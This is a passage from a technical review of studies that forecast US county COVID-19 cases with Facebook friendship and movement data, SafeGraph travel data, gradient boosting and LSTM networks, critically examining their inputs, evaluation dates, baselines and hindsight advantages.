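| New cases per 10,000 (log) | 3.04 | 2.83 | 2.64 | 2.40 |
| Change in SPC (log) | 3.33 | 3.14 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Stay Put, mean | 24% | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Stay Put, slope | −0.35 | −0.41 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Change in Movement, mean | −10% | −11% | −13% | −14% |
| Change in Movement, slope | 0.78 | 0.12 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
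| Average daily low (°F) | 41 | 45 | 48 | 52 |
| Average daily high (°F) | 60 | 66 | 69 | 73 |

With four weeks of each input, the model could learn for itself how long a change in movement takes to affect cases.

The change in SPC is easy to misread. Vahedi and colleagues calculate SPC from cumulative case rates, so its change over a week measures how many new cases the connected counties had that week. It does not measure whether their outbreaks were speeding up. For the earlier example of two connected counties, with three quarters and one quarter of the weight and 40 and 8 new cases per 10,000, the input is

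$$0.75 \ln 41 + 0.25 \ln 9 \approx 3.33,$$

which corresponds to about 27 cases per 10,000, compared with 32 for a plain average. This follows the description in their results section; the formula in their methods section has no logarithm.

The slope describes the trend within a week. Suppose Change in Movement is −12, −11, −10, −10, −9, −8 and −10 percent from Sunday to Saturday. Vahedi and colleagues standardized both the daily values and the days before fitting a line. If they did this separately for each week, the slope equals the correlation between value and day, here 0.78. A county with the same pattern but swings ten times as large would also get 0.78, so the slope measures how steady a trend is, not how large. The slope of Stay Put probably also reflects weekly routine, since that measure has no weekday baseline.

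The table contains 32 of the row's 44 numbers. Two more, the average cumulative case rate in the county and the average SPC, describe only the oldest week. They roughly indicate how many people in the county and in connected counties had already been infected and might be immune. The other ten, which never change, are population density, median income, the 2016 Republican vote share, and the percentages of residents who are male, over 65, African American, Hispanic, Native American, rural or college-educated.

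Facebook data supplied 21 of the 44 numbers, 16 for movement and five for SPC. The plain model received only the other 23. By the last forecast date, each of the 3,103 counties had up to 43 training rows, or about 133,000 in total. Vahedi and colleagues trained a separate model for each forecast horizon, which took 12 to 13 minutes on a desktop computer.

### The matching SafeGraph data

The SafeGraph model also had 21 extra inputs, chosen to resemble Facebook's. The share of phones that never left home replaced Stay Put, and the change in median distance traveled from home since February replaced Change in Movement. Another version added 16 more inputs, based on time spent at home and the share of phones that spent more than six hours a day at another location, as people do at a full-time job.

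The Facebook and SafeGraph data also differed in preparation. Vahedi and colleagues smoothed the SafeGraph measures with a seven-day rolling average, then averaged the results by week. If each rolling average covered a day and the six days before it, the SafeGraph figure for the week to October 24 included data from as early as October 12. The Facebook figure for the same week would have been more current.

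In place of friendships, the SafeGraph model used a flow connectedness index (FCI), based on how many phones from each county visited the other on a given day:

$$\text{FCI}_{ij} = \frac{\text{visits}_{ij} + \text{visits}_{ji}}{\text{devices}_i \times \text{devices}_j}.$$

Flow proximity to cases (FPC) is the average case rate of other counties with these values as weights, just as SPC uses the SCI.

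As with SPC, these weights take no account of how many people live in each county. Take a county with 4,000 phones in the data. It exchanges 200 visits a day with a small neighbor that has 1,000 phones and 10 new cases per 10,000 residents. It exchanges 8,000 visits a day with a city that has 100,000 phones and 50 new cases per 10,000. The index is 0.00005 for the neighbor and 0.00002 for the city, so

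$$\text{FPC} = \frac{5 \times 10 + 2 \times 50}{5 + 2} \approx 21.$$

About 98% of the visits are to or from the city, but the city gets only 29% of the weight. Weighting by visits would give 49. Flückiger and Ludwig avoided this underweighting in Germany by using each district's share of total travel.

Vahedi and colleagues chose the matching formula to make the two networks comparable, and they acknowledge that it may have weakened the SafeGraph data. They therefore compared friendship data with only one way of using travel data, and probably not the best one.

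### A fixed network and a daily one

Vahedi and colleagues recalculated the travel weights every day but kept the friendship weights the same throughout. Daily recalculation helps only if travel patterns change, as they can during a lockdown or a holiday, and by late 2020 they had mostly stopped changing.

Pullano, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing US Spatial Connectivity and Implications for Geographical Disease Dynamics*, used the same SafeGraph dataset to track travel between counties from January 2019 to March 2021. In April 2020 visits fell from 45 million a day to about 25 million, and the average county had travel links with 23% fewer counties than a year earlier. They found no other major disruption, and no change in November 2020, when officials were urging people to keep their distance. That month falls within Vahedi and colleagues' test period.

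In the preprint *Characterizing US spatial connectivity*, the same team (Pullano, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues) found that an epidemic model with a travel network fixed at its March 2020 values reproduced the spread of the first wave about as well as one with a changing network. They compared the models on when the virus reached each county with more than about 11,000 people. The result suggests that daily updates to the network added little, but predicting weekly cases is a different task, and the team warns against applying the results to later stages of the pandemic.

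Daily weights also add noise. SafeGraph added random noise for privacy and left out links with fewer than two phones. Pullano and colleagues found that links between rural counties were the least likely to persist from year to year.

The calculation of FPC may have made this worse. According to the formula in the methods section, the weekly change in FPC is its value at the end of the week minus its value at the start, both based on cumulative cases. Suppose a county has equal ties on Sunday to two others with 400 and 200 cumulative cases per 10,000. Both counties report 20 new cases per 10,000 during the week. By Saturday, people are traveling slightly more to the first county, so the weights are 55% and 45%. FPC rises from 300 to

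$$0.55 \times 420 + 0.45 \times 220 = 330,$$

a change of 30, although both counties had only 20 new cases. With friendship weights the change would be exactly 20. Small shifts in where people go on different days could therefore look like new infections.

### One week ahead, with and without the data

Vahedi and colleagues made forecasts on 14 consecutive Sundays, from October 25, 2020 to January 24, 2021. The table gives the average errors of the one-week-ahead forecasts.

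| Model | MAE, cases | RMSE, cases | MAE per 10,000 | RMSE per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.60 | 338.32 | 10.04 | 16.88 |
| With Facebook data | 64.33 | 308.49 | 9.48 | 16.23 |
| With SafeGraph data | 64.86 | 318.00 | 9.64 | 16.41 |
| With richer SafeGraph data | 66.32 | 345.04 | 9.60 | 16.37 |

Facebook data reduced the MAE by 7.6% for cases and 5.6% for cases per 10,000. SafeGraph data reduced it by 6.8% and 4.0%. The difference between the Facebook and SafeGraph models is half a case per county, too small to favor either source after 14 weeks.

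The richer SafeGraph model had a lower MAE in cases than the plain model but a higher RMSE. Its errors per 10,000 residents were slightly smaller than the simpler SafeGraph model's. It therefore seems to have done well in most counties and made a few very large errors in populous ones. In a single week, an error of about 7,500 cases in one county that another model forecast perfectly would be enough to raise the RMSE from 318 to 345.

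The 7.6% improvement is the study's most direct measure of what the Facebook data added, but some of it may have little to do with Facebook. The plain model had no information about cases in other counties, and adding a simple average of cases in neighboring counties might have produced much of the same improvement. Vahedi and colleagues did not report a model with such an average, so the comparison does not show whether Facebook friendships improve forecasts more than geographic proximity does.

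### Two to four weeks ahead

For longer horizons, the article compares the models only with the Forecast Hub's persistence baseline and ensemble. The table shows the average percentage reduction in MAE, and negative numbers mean the new model was worse.

| Horizon | Facebook vs. persistence | SafeGraph vs. persistence | Facebook vs. ensemble | SafeGraph vs. ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | −3.57% | −6.69% | −16.27% | −19.40% |
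| 2 weeks | 6.46% | 4.48% | −6.36% | −8.26% |
| 3 weeks | 13.32% | 14.28% | −0.08% | 1.61% |
| 4 weeks | 19.30% | 20.22% | 4.58% | 6.27% |

In one-week-ahead forecasts, the Facebook model was slightly less accurate than repeating the latest count. The plain model must have been worse still, probably by about 12%, though this is rough because the percentages are averages over dates. The Facebook data therefore improved the model to nearly the accuracy of that baseline.

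The gain at four weeks is much larger, at 19.30%, but persistence cannot follow a trend, and this adds more error at longer horizons. Seven forecast dates account for nearly all of the gain: the five from October 25 to November 22, mostly during the fall rise, and January 10 and 17, when cases were falling. On the other seven dates, the Facebook model beat persistence by an average of only 1.3%. A model using only past cases might also have done well on the seven good dates.

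All the models, including those with Facebook and SafeGraph data, forecast too few cases nationally before mid-November and too many after January 10. They were slow to follow both the rise and the fall in cases, which is another sign that the extra data gave limited early warning.

The ensemble is a harder test because many of its member models could also follow trends. The Facebook model beat it on eight of the 14 dates when forecasting two weeks ahead, nine at three weeks and eight at four. But it did so much worse on some of the other dates that its average performance was clearly better only at four weeks. Vahedi and colleagues also tested their model retrospectively, which gave it an advantage.

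The choice of dates had a large effect on the results. In an earlier version of the study from February, *Predicting County-Level COVID-19 Cases using Spatiotemporal Machine Learning*, Vahedi, Karimzadeh and Zoraghein (2021) used only five forecast dates between October 24 and November 28, and reported that their model's RMSE was 58% lower than the ensemble's on average over two to four weeks. In the later version, the model's advantage in MAE was between −6% and 5% over 14 dates that included the winter holidays. The two results give very different impressions of the model, though they are not directly comparable because they use different metrics.

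The February version also concluded that friendships were a better proxy for human interaction than phone data. In the final version, the Facebook model did better than the SafeGraph model at one and two weeks but worse at three and four. Without the results for December 20, the Facebook model would have done better at every horizon. On that date, it was 26.90% worse than persistence at three weeks and 19.51% worse at four, while the SafeGraph model was 2.66% worse at three weeks and 5.86% better at four.

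### The holidays

The Facebook model had larger errors than persistence at all four horizons on both December 20 and January 3. Its worst result was on January 3, when its one-week error was 50.03% larger than that of persistence. Without that date, its average one-week improvement over persistence would rise from −3.57% to zero.

On January 3, the persistence forecast used only the week that had just ended, while the XGBoost model also used Christmas week, when reported cases were unusually low. This may have made its forecast too low just before the January peak. SPC could not correct the error, because reported cases in the connected counties fell over the same holiday, which would have seemed to confirm that the epidemic was slowing. The SafeGraph model did just as badly, with an error 50.57% larger than that of persistence.

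Holiday reporting also produced some of the model's largest improvements over persistence. On January 10, when persistence started from the inflated January peak, the Facebook model beat it by 28.44% at two weeks, 41.67% at three and 47.67% at four. Reporting problems therefore affected the averages in both directions, and most of this effect was unrelated to people's movement or their friendships elsewhere.

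State reporting caused forecast errors outside the holidays too. On November 1 the model predicted too few cases across much of Georgia and Texas, and a week later it predicted too many there. Kentucky had the opposite pattern. The errors in Georgia followed the state line almost exactly. The virus spreads across state lines, but counties within a state often share rules and delays for reporting tests.

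Vahedi and colleagues also calculated 95% prediction intervals. Added up across counties, their model's intervals always included the reported national total, while the persistence baseline's missed it a few times. But adding up the lower ends and the upper ends assumes that every county is unusually low or high at once. If 100 counties each have an interval of ±20 cases and their errors are independent, the interval for the total should be about ±200, but adding the ends gives ±2,000. An interval that wide will usually contain the right answer, so including the national total is weak evidence that the county intervals were accurate.

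### Rural and urban counties

To check whether the model also worked in rural areas, Vahedi and colleagues classified 2,391 counties as mostly rural and 712 as mostly urban, then compared the Facebook model with persistence in each group.

Measured in cases per 10,000 residents, the Facebook model had lower median errors than persistence at two to four weeks in both groups, but the middle half of its errors was more widely spread. Errors in raw case counts were smaller in rural counties because those counties have fewer cases. Per 10,000 residents, both models' errors varied more in rural counties.

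The results are encouraging for rural areas, but they come from a single forecast date, November 8, when cases were rising and the model outperformed persistence nationwide by 17% to 28% at those horizons. Vahedi and colleagues did not report the plain model's results in rural counties, so it is unclear whether the improvement there came from the Facebook data or the algorithm.

### What the feature ranking means

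Vahedi and colleagues also ranked the inputs by importance for each combination of 14 dates and four horizons, which gave 56 rankings. In the Facebook model, the county's own new cases in the latest week always ranked first, and the latest weekly change in SPC always ranked second. In the SafeGraph model, the change in FPC ranked second in only 11. Movement inputs mattered less in the Facebook model than in the SafeGraph model.

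SPC ranked second in importance every time, so the model relied heavily on it, but this doesn't show that SPC made the forecasts much better. Importance in tree models usually reflects how often the trees split on an input or how much those splits reduce the error in training. When two inputs contain similar information, the trees can use either one. A county's own cases, its neighbors' cases and its SPC often rise together, so if SPC were removed, the trees would use the others instead and the error might hardly change.

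The low ranking of movement is also hard to interpret. The 16 movement columns partly repeat each other, so their importance is split among them, while most of the information in SPC may be in one column. Importance is often expressed as a share of a fixed total, so if SPC has a larger share than FPC, less is left for movement in the SPC model, even if movement data are equally useful in both models.

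The gap between SPC and FPC could also result from the weights that favor small counties, the daily noise, or both, so it doesn't show that friendships matter more than travel. The FPC formula also includes the home county, where people make most of their trips, so FPC may largely repeat the county's own cases.

### Separating SPC from movement

The Facebook model added SPC, Stay Put and Change in Movement together, so its 5.27-case improvement over the plain model is their combined effect. Separating the effect of friendship from that of movement would require four models: the plain one, one with only SPC added, one with only the movement data added, and one with both. Vahedi and colleagues reported only the first and last. The table shows two invented sets of results for the other two models, both consistent with the reported figures.

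| Model | MAE if SPC does nearly all the work | MAE if SPC and movement overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (reported) | 69.60 | 69.60 |
| SPC only (invented) | 64.50 | 66.00 |
| Movement only (invented) | 69.30 | 66.00 |
| Both (reported) | 64.33 | 64.33 |

In the first case, a forecaster could drop the movement data and lose almost no accuracy. In the second, each type of data is useful alone but adds less when combined with the other. The feature ranking fits the first case somewhat better, but for the reasons above it cannot rule out the second.

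Kuchler and colleagues tested SPC separately by adding it alone to a random forest that already included data on nearby cases. This reduced the RMSE in all 14 test periods, by 6 to 7% in the two periods from mid-April to mid-May 2020 and by 0.7% to 4.8% in each later period. In the 1,976 counties with both phone-location and symptom-search data, adding SPC reduced the error in ten periods, made no difference in one and slightly increased the error in three. These errors are on a log scale and cover two-week periods, so subtracting the reductions from the 7.6% improvement would not give the share due to movement. But the results make it plausible that SPC produced a good part of that improvement, and that some of the rest came simply from adding data on cases in other counties.

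Neither study includes such a separate test for Stay Put or Change in Movement. Vahedi and colleagues published their full table of inputs in October 2021, so other researchers could train the two missing models.

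## 2020 to 2023: neural networks using Facebook data

In September 2020, more than a year before the gradient-boosted model appeared, Le, Ibrahim and colleagues at Facebook published a neural network for county forecasts in *Neural Relational Autoregression for High-Resolution COVID-19 Forecasting*. The network used Stay Put and Change in Movement but no friendship data, because it learned the links between counties from case counts. The University of Colorado group behind the gradient-boosted model released a second network, COVID-LSTM, as a preprint in September 2021 and a journal article in 2023. It used both movement and friendship data and had much lower errors than the Forecast Hub ensemble at three and four weeks. Neither team reported a version without the Facebook data.

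### Links learned from case counts

Neural Relational Autoregression forecasts daily cases in two parts. One is an autoregressive model in which recent cases in any county can raise the forecast for any other. The other is a multiplier between 0 and 1, which lowers the forecast where behavior or policy is slowing the virus. With $y_{j,t}$ as the new cases in county $j$ on day $t$, the expected number in county $i$ on the next day is

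$$\lambda_{i,t+1} = \beta_{i,t}\sum_{\ell=0}^{p-1}\sum_{j} w^{\ell}_{ij}\, y_{j,t-\ell},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from county $j$ to county $i$, $p$ is the number of past days and $\beta_{i,t}$ is the multiplier.

Suppose the model uses only the latest day. A county had 20 cases, and two linked counties had 100 and 40. If its weight on its own cases is 0.9, the two links are 0.10 and 0.05, and the multiplier is 0.8, the forecast is

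$$0.8 \times (0.9 \times 20 + 0.10 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 40) = 24.$$

If people start staying home and the multiplier drops to 0.6, the forecast falls to 18. If cases in the first linked county double instead, the forecast rises to 32.

About 3,100 counties allow some 9.6 million possible links, but by early September 2020 those counties had reported only about half a million daily counts. A model with so many links and so little data can easily fit noise. To avoid this, statisticians often penalize links so that most become exactly zero. Le and colleagues instead encouraged links between many counties, reasoning that the same virus was spreading in all of them. They assumed that the link strengths came from a single bell curve, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and tuned its center and width.

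A recurrent neural network calculates the multiplier. Its inputs are the two Facebook movement measures, Google's mobility data, a Facebook survey of COVID-like symptoms, doctor visits related to COVID-19, state testing totals and the weather. Movement can therefore scale a county's forecast up or down, but it does not affect the links. The model holds all these inputs at their last observed values during the forecast period, so a forecast made just after a holiday would extend the holiday's movement over the next two weeks.

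### How Facebook tested its model

Le and colleagues compared their forecasts with those of county models with at least ten forecasts submitted to the Hub since July 5, 2020. For each date, they chose the model's settings using the preceding 21 days of data, then retrained it on all data up to that date. Their model ranked first by average MAE at every horizon. From May 11 to June 27, it was usually more accurate at 7 and 14 days than models from Google and Columbia University.

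The listed competitors do not include the persistence baseline or the ensemble. The test was also retrospective, since Facebook began publishing its forecasts for all US counties only in October.

They then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. Without links between counties, the forecasts were acceptable for one or two days and then quickly got worse. This suggests that the links mattered a lot, but the comparison may exaggerate their value. Repeating last week's count remains a reasonable forecast for longer than two days, so the version without links probably made poor use of each county's own history.

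Another test changed the distribution the model assumes for daily counts. With a mean of $\lambda = 100$ cases, the common Poisson distribution has a standard deviation of 10, which is too small for counts with backlogs and sudden outbreaks. The negative binomial distribution has a variance of $\lambda + \lambda^2/\nu$, so its standard deviation is about 33 when $\nu = 10$. Using the negative binomial reduced the error at every horizon.

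None of these tests removed the movement data. In June 2020, Facebook said it might check whether its mobility maps improved the performance of a related model for Austria, according to Facebook AI's *Using AI to help health experts address the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). By October the maps were among the inputs to the US model, but the paper reports no such check.

The same account, updated in June 2021 when Facebook released the model's code, reports that counties the model had learned to treat as statistically similar had a Social Connectedness Index two to eight times as high as unrelated counties. Facebook AI presents this as evidence that the index is useful for forecasting. The result could equally mean that a model with enough case data can recover much of the friendship network without being given it.

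Distance could also explain the difference, because neighboring counties tend to have both similar epidemics and many friendships between them. Bailey and colleagues estimated that counties 10% farther apart have 15% fewer friendships, which implies one-eighth as many at about three and a half times the distance. Comparing counties at similar distances would therefore have been more informative.

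### One county's path through COVID-LSTM

COVID-LSTM takes ten inputs for each county and week. Four are new cases, average cumulative cases, and the average daily low and high temperatures. The other six come from Facebook: the averages of Stay Put and Change in Movement, the slope of each within the week, the weekly change in Social Proximity to Cases (SPC), and its longer-term average. Lucas and colleagues leave the home county out of SPC.

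In the ten weeks ending October 31, 2020, the invented county of 40,000 people from the previous section had 20, 22, 24, 28, 34, 40, 52, 64, 80 and 98 new cases per week. These counts and the nine other inputs for each week form a grid of 100 numbers. The network processes the grid one week at a time, starting with August 23 to 29.

The first layer has 64 LSTM units, each of which stores a number and updates it every week. With $c_t$ as the stored number, the update is

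$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the new information, $f_t$ is the share of the old value to keep and $i_t$ is the share of the new information to add. If a unit holds 0.5, keeps 90% of it and adds 30% of a new value of 0.8, it then holds 0.45 + 0.24 = 0.69. A third gate controls how much of this the unit passes on. In training, a unit might come to respond to several weeks of rising cases, or to a rise in movement two weeks before.

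A second layer of 64 LSTM units processes the output of the first. A dense layer then reduces the result to 32 numbers, and the output node combines them into a single forecast.

Ten networks with the same design do this separately. They start from different random values, so their forecasts differ somewhat after training. If they predict 96, 101, 104, 107, 109, 113, 115, 118, 124 and 190 cases for the coming week, COVID-LSTM forecasts the median, 111. The extreme value, 190, would raise the average to 118.

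Each network has 54,337 adjustable parameters, calculated from the standard formulas for these layers. For the one-week forecast on October 31, each county could supply about 20 training examples, since the data began in April and each example needs ten weeks of inputs and an eleventh as the target. Many small counties supplied far fewer because Lucas and colleagues dropped any example containing a week with zero cases. A county whose last week with zero cases ended on August 15 had only one example left. The training examples therefore came mostly from larger counties, although the networks made forecasts for small ones too.

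COVID-LSTM uses friendship data only as one average per county, calculated with the SPC formula. The German study *Combining Graph Neural Networks and Spatio-temporal Disease Models to Predict COVID-19 Cases* (2021) instead uses a graph neural network, which can use the links between places directly. Its Facebook data also include colocation, which measures how likely people from two districts are to be in the same place and is closer to contact than friendship or the number of map tiles someone visits. Lucas and colleagues suggest that letting a network learn from spatial data directly could improve COVID-LSTM.

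### The 17-week test

Lucas and colleagues tested COVID-LSTM on 17 weekly dates from October 31, 2020 to February 20, 2021, a period that included the winter rise, the peak and much of the decline. The table gives the average MAE in cases per county.

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-LSTM | 87.29 | 110.97 | 121.46 | 133.22 |
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 78.77 | 121.87 | 155.40 | 183.32 |
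| Persistence baseline | 91.13 | 139.55 | 180.14 | 214.62 |
| Neural Relational Autoregression | 98.31 | 156.96 | 192.08 | 213.10 |
| Google–Harvard model | 136.07 | 200.91 | 259.87 | 321.32 |

COVID-LSTM's error was 11% larger than the ensemble's at one week, but 9% smaller at two weeks, 22% smaller at three and 27% smaller at four. Lucas and colleagues call it the first model to beat the ensemble on average at any horizon. To support this, they cite an evaluation of death forecasts, which is weak support for a claim about cases.

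Facebook's own model did worse than persistence at one to three weeks and only slightly better at four. Facebook AI describes the model as consistently among the most accurate, based on its rank against other models. Both findings can be true if many of those models also did worse than persistence. Facebook AI also reports that accuracy dropped briefly when vaccines became widely available and recovered after it added vaccination data.

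Two more models had one-week errors of 458 and 811 cases, but they covered only about 490 and 199 counties. Percentage errors in the 50 most populous counties give a fairer comparison. There, the two models had one-week errors of 24.9% and 24.3%, close to those of the other models.

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-LSTM | 22.06% | 29.29% | 35.60% | 38.30% |
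| Forecast Hub ensemble | 19.72% | 32.33% | 42.95% | 43.31% |
| Persistence baseline | 23.30% | 37.64% | 51.09% | 51.39% |
| Neural Relational Autoregression | 21.91% | 42.39% | 57.12% | 54.16% |

COVID-LSTM and the ensemble rank the same on both measures, so a few very large counties do not explain the result. But percentage errors are larger for forecasts that are too high than for forecasts that are too low by the same factor. Repeating the old count gives an error of 100% when a county falls from 1,000 cases to 500, but only 50% when it rises from 500 to 1,000. The decline after January therefore has a large effect on these averages.

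The gains at three and four weeks are large, but they come from a single winter wave. Forecasts made in neighboring weeks cover many of the same events, so the 17 dates provide much less evidence than 17 separate outbreaks would.

The advantage over persistence at one week is less certain, because it was only 3.84 cases per county and varying the number of weeks of input changed the error by more than that. With seven weeks of input the error was 94.21, worse than persistence, and with eleven it was 86.05. Lucas and colleagues had chosen ten weeks using only training data, so they did not pick the input length that did best in the test.

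Lucas and colleagues also adapted the network to produce the Hub's seven quantiles. In plots of one-week forecasts for six counties, most of the 95% intervals contained the reported count. The count for Los Angeles fell outside its interval in the week of January 16, when reported cases dropped by about 40%. They do not report a weighted interval score or how often the intervals contained the reported count across all counties.

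### Smoothed cases and the bias toward persistence

When Lucas and colleagues added up COVID-LSTM's county forecasts, the one-week national totals were too low while cases were rising and too high while they were falling. They call this a bias toward persistence, because the forecasts stayed too close to recent counts, and the ensemble had it too. At four weeks, the bias was weaker in COVID-LSTM but still obvious in the ensemble, which fits COVID-LSTM's larger advantage at four weeks.

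Some of the bias may come from how Lucas and colleagues prepared the data. They trained COVID-LSTM on a seven-day rolling average of cases but tested it mainly against the raw counts. They do not say whether each average covered a day and the six before it or was centered on the day. A centered average needs data from the following three days, which a live forecast would not have for the most recent days. The project page, the Geospatial Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Lab's *COVID-LSTM*, describes a script that produces forecasts for a given Sunday in the Hub's format, which makes the backward-looking average more likely.

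A backward-looking average runs about three days behind the raw counts. If cases are growing by 20% a week, a perfect forecast of the smoothed count would be too low for the raw count by

$$1 - 1.2^{-3/7} \approx 7.5\%.$$

It would be too high when cases fall. This can't be the only cause, since the ensemble's forecasts were biased in the same direction.

The smoothing also helps explain why COVID-LSTM's one-week MAE fell by 28% when Lucas and colleagues scored it against smoothed cases. With a backward-looking average, 43% of the smoothed total for the coming week comes from days in the week that has just ended, whose case counts are already known when the forecast is made. The 28% improvement therefore reflects an easier task as well as less noise, although Lucas and colleagues argue that scoring against smoothed cases is fairer to the models. The MAE fell less at longer horizons, from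 121.46 to 103.79 at three weeks and from 133.22 to 121.76 at four.

If they used centered averages instead, the problem would be more serious, because about 12% of the latest week's input would come from data for the first three days after the forecast date, which no forecaster could have had.

Later corrections to the case counts could also have given COVID-LSTM an advantage. Lucas and colleagues describe downloading Johns Hopkins data for April 2020 to February 2021 but do not mention using the counts as they stood on each forecast date, so corrected counts probably entered the training data and the inputs. Only a comparison of forecasts made in real time could fully remove this advantage.

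### The test with demographic variables

Lucas and colleagues also built a hybrid network that combined the weekly series with eight fixed county variables: population density, median household income, the percentages of Black, Hispanic, Indigenous and older residents, the share of land that was rural, and Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote. The one-week MAE was 88.05 with these variables and 87.29 without them. They conclude that most of the predictive power came from the weekly inputs and the Facebook data.

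The test supports the narrower conclusion that demographic variables did not improve one-week forecasts once the network had the other inputs. It does not show how much each of those other inputs contributed. The demographic result could be the same even if a network with only past cases and temperature also had an error of 87.

Demographics were also unlikely to help much. A county's income or age structure hardly changes over four months, so it cannot help predict a turn in the epidemic, and its lasting effects are already reflected in ten weeks of case counts. Lucas and colleagues similarly left out school closures and business restrictions because changes in policy and behavior show up in current and past cases. The same reasoning applies to Stay Put and Change in Movement.

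The gradient-boosting study gives a rough idea of how COVID-LSTM might have performed without the Facebook data. Removing the data in that study raised the one-week error by about 8%. The same increase would take COVID-LSTM's error from 87.29 to about 94, slightly worse than persistence, so the Facebook data could account for its whole advantage over persistence at one week. At four weeks, however, COVID-LSTM's error was 38% below that of persistence. The Facebook data would need a far larger effect than anyone had measured to explain that gap, so the network's use of case history probably accounts for much of it.

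Later work also shows that a county LSTM can produce usable forecasts without Facebook data. *Fine-Grained Forecasting of COVID-19 Trends at the County Level* describes a network that uses case and death counts to forecast up to two weeks ahead. It first learns patterns common to the whole country and then adapts to local ones. This does not show how much accuracy COVID-LSTM would have lost without its six Facebook inputs. Retraining COVID-LSTM without them would measure this directly. Later researchers ran this kind of test on a friendship feature in another model.

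### Why an LSTM failed in one study and succeeded in the other

The forecasts from the LSTM in the gradient-boosting study were typically off by a factor of almost four. Vahedi and colleagues attributed this to too little training data, but that explanation is hard to accept because COVID-LSTM had fewer training examples per county. Two of the same researchers trained COVID-LSTM on data from almost the same months and counties, and its longer input window and the rule about zero weeks reduced the number of examples.

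The two LSTMs differed in several other ways:

| | LSTM in the gradient-boosting study | COVID-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Logarithm of new cases per 10,000, plus one | New cases, smoothed |
| Weeks of input | 4 | 10 |
| Weeks with zero cases | Kept | Dropped from training |
| Demographic inputs | Yes | No |
| Forecast | One network | Median of ten networks |
| Competitors | Four other machine learning methods | Forecast Hub models |

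Some of these can be ruled out as the main cause. The hybrid version of COVID-LSTM did well with demographic inputs, so those inputs alone do not make an LSTM fail. Bad luck in a single run is also unlikely, since Vahedi and colleagues ran every method ten times and XGBoost performed best each time. Taking the median of ten networks reduces random variation, but it would not correct the forecast if all ten were off by a factor of four.

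The longer window may have helped, because four weeks is a short sequence for an LSTM to learn from. But the other methods did well with four weeks, so the earlier LSTM more likely did poorly because of a fault in its setup or training. Its result is poor evidence that LSTMs are unsuited to county forecasts.

COVID-LSTM's success also depended on its target. It was trained to minimize squared errors in case counts, so an error of 1,000 cases in Los Angeles counted 10,000 times as much as an error of 10 in a small county. This suits a test scored by MAE in cases. XGBoost predicted logarithms of rates, so proportional errors counted about equally in large and small counties. A comparison using errors per 10,000 residents might have been less favorable to COVID-LSTM, but Lucas and colleagues did not report one.

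Lucas and colleagues also did not test COVID-LSTM against XGBoost. Both models were compared with the Hub's persistence baseline, which COVID-LSTM beat by 38% at four weeks and XGBoost by 19%. But the two studies seem to have scored forecasts differently. XGBoost with Facebook data had an average one-week error of 64.33 and never beat persistence by more than 15.83% on any date, so persistence's average error in that study was at most about 76. Lucas and colleagues report 91.13 for the same baseline, even though most of their additional weeks were in February, when cases were much lower. The reason for this difference is unclear, and COVID-LSTM's apparent advantage over XGBoost will remain uncertain until someone scores both models on the same dates and counties.

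## 2021 to 2024: what real-time evaluations showed

Vahedi et al. and Lucas et al. produced their Facebook-based forecasts after the weeks they covered had passed, while the Forecast Hub's teams had to submit theirs before the cases were reported. Comparisons between the two are therefore uneven. Evaluations published from 2021 onward give some idea of how much this difference in timing matters and how well anyone forecast cases at the time.

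### How hindsight improves a forecast

Corrected case counts are the most direct advantage. Suppose a county reports 210 cases for the week to September 26 and 330 for the week to October 3, but 110 of the 330 are from August tests that a laboratory had just sent in. Two weeks later, the health department moves those 110 cases to August, leaving 220 for the week to October 3. The county reports 230 cases for the week to October 10.

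The table compares two forecasts for that last week. One repeats the latest count, as the persistence baseline does. The other extends the trend by adding the latest weekly change to that count.

| | With the data of October 4 | With the corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Latest two weeks | 210, 330 | 210, 220 |
| Persistence forecast | 330 (error 100) | 220 (error 10) |
| Trend forecast | 450 (error 220) | 230 (error 0) |

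A researcher who tests the trend model a year later will use the corrected data and get an error of 0, while the persistence forecast that the Hub stored in October has an error of 100. The trend model seems far better, but with the data available on October 4, its error would have been more than twice that of the persistence forecast.

To avoid this, researchers can train and run a model on the data as they stood on each forecast date, provided someone saved those versions. The COVIDcast database, which Reinhart and colleagues (2021) describe in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, lets users request data "as of" a past date. Researchers can still score the model against the corrected count, which is the better record of what happened.

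Researchers who test a model in hindsight also know how cases moved during the test period. By mid-2021, they knew that cases had risen steeply in the fall and declined after January. A test on those months favors any model that follows trends over one that repeats the latest count, even if the researchers didn't choose the dates for that reason.

Choosing a model after seeing its test results adds a further advantage. Suppose five versions of a model are equally good, with a true average error of 70 cases, and luck in a short test shifts each result by about 3 cases. If the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the five will on average score

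$$70 - 1.16 \times 3 \approx 66.5,$$

an apparent improvement of 5% that would disappear in the next test. In practice the versions share much of their luck because they forecast the same weeks, so the effect is usually smaller.

### Five outside signals, tested on data vintages

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, removed most of these advantages. They added five signals, one at a time, to a simple autoregressive model and measured the change in accuracy. None of the five measured movement, as Stay Put and Change in Movement do, or social proximity to cases (SPC). One came from a survey run in partnership with Facebook, but it asked people about illness around them.

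| Signal | Delay | Later revisions | Gain over past cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims: confirmed COVID-19 | 3–5 days | Large but regular | Among the largest one week ahead |
| Insurance claims: COVID-like illness, first source | 3–5 days | Large but regular | Almost none |
| Insurance claims: COVID-like illness, second source | 3–5 days | Large but regular | Among the largest one week ahead |
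| Survey: share of people who know someone ill locally | 2 days | Rare | Largest three weeks ahead |
| Google searches for loss of smell or taste | At least a week | None expected | Moderate |

The forecasts covered 306 hospital referral regions, which are groups of counties that rely on the same major hospitals. Even the smallest has about 125,000 people, more than at least four fifths of US counties. With $Y_t$ as the average daily case rate over the past week and $X_t$ as the outside signal, the forecast for $a$ days ahead was

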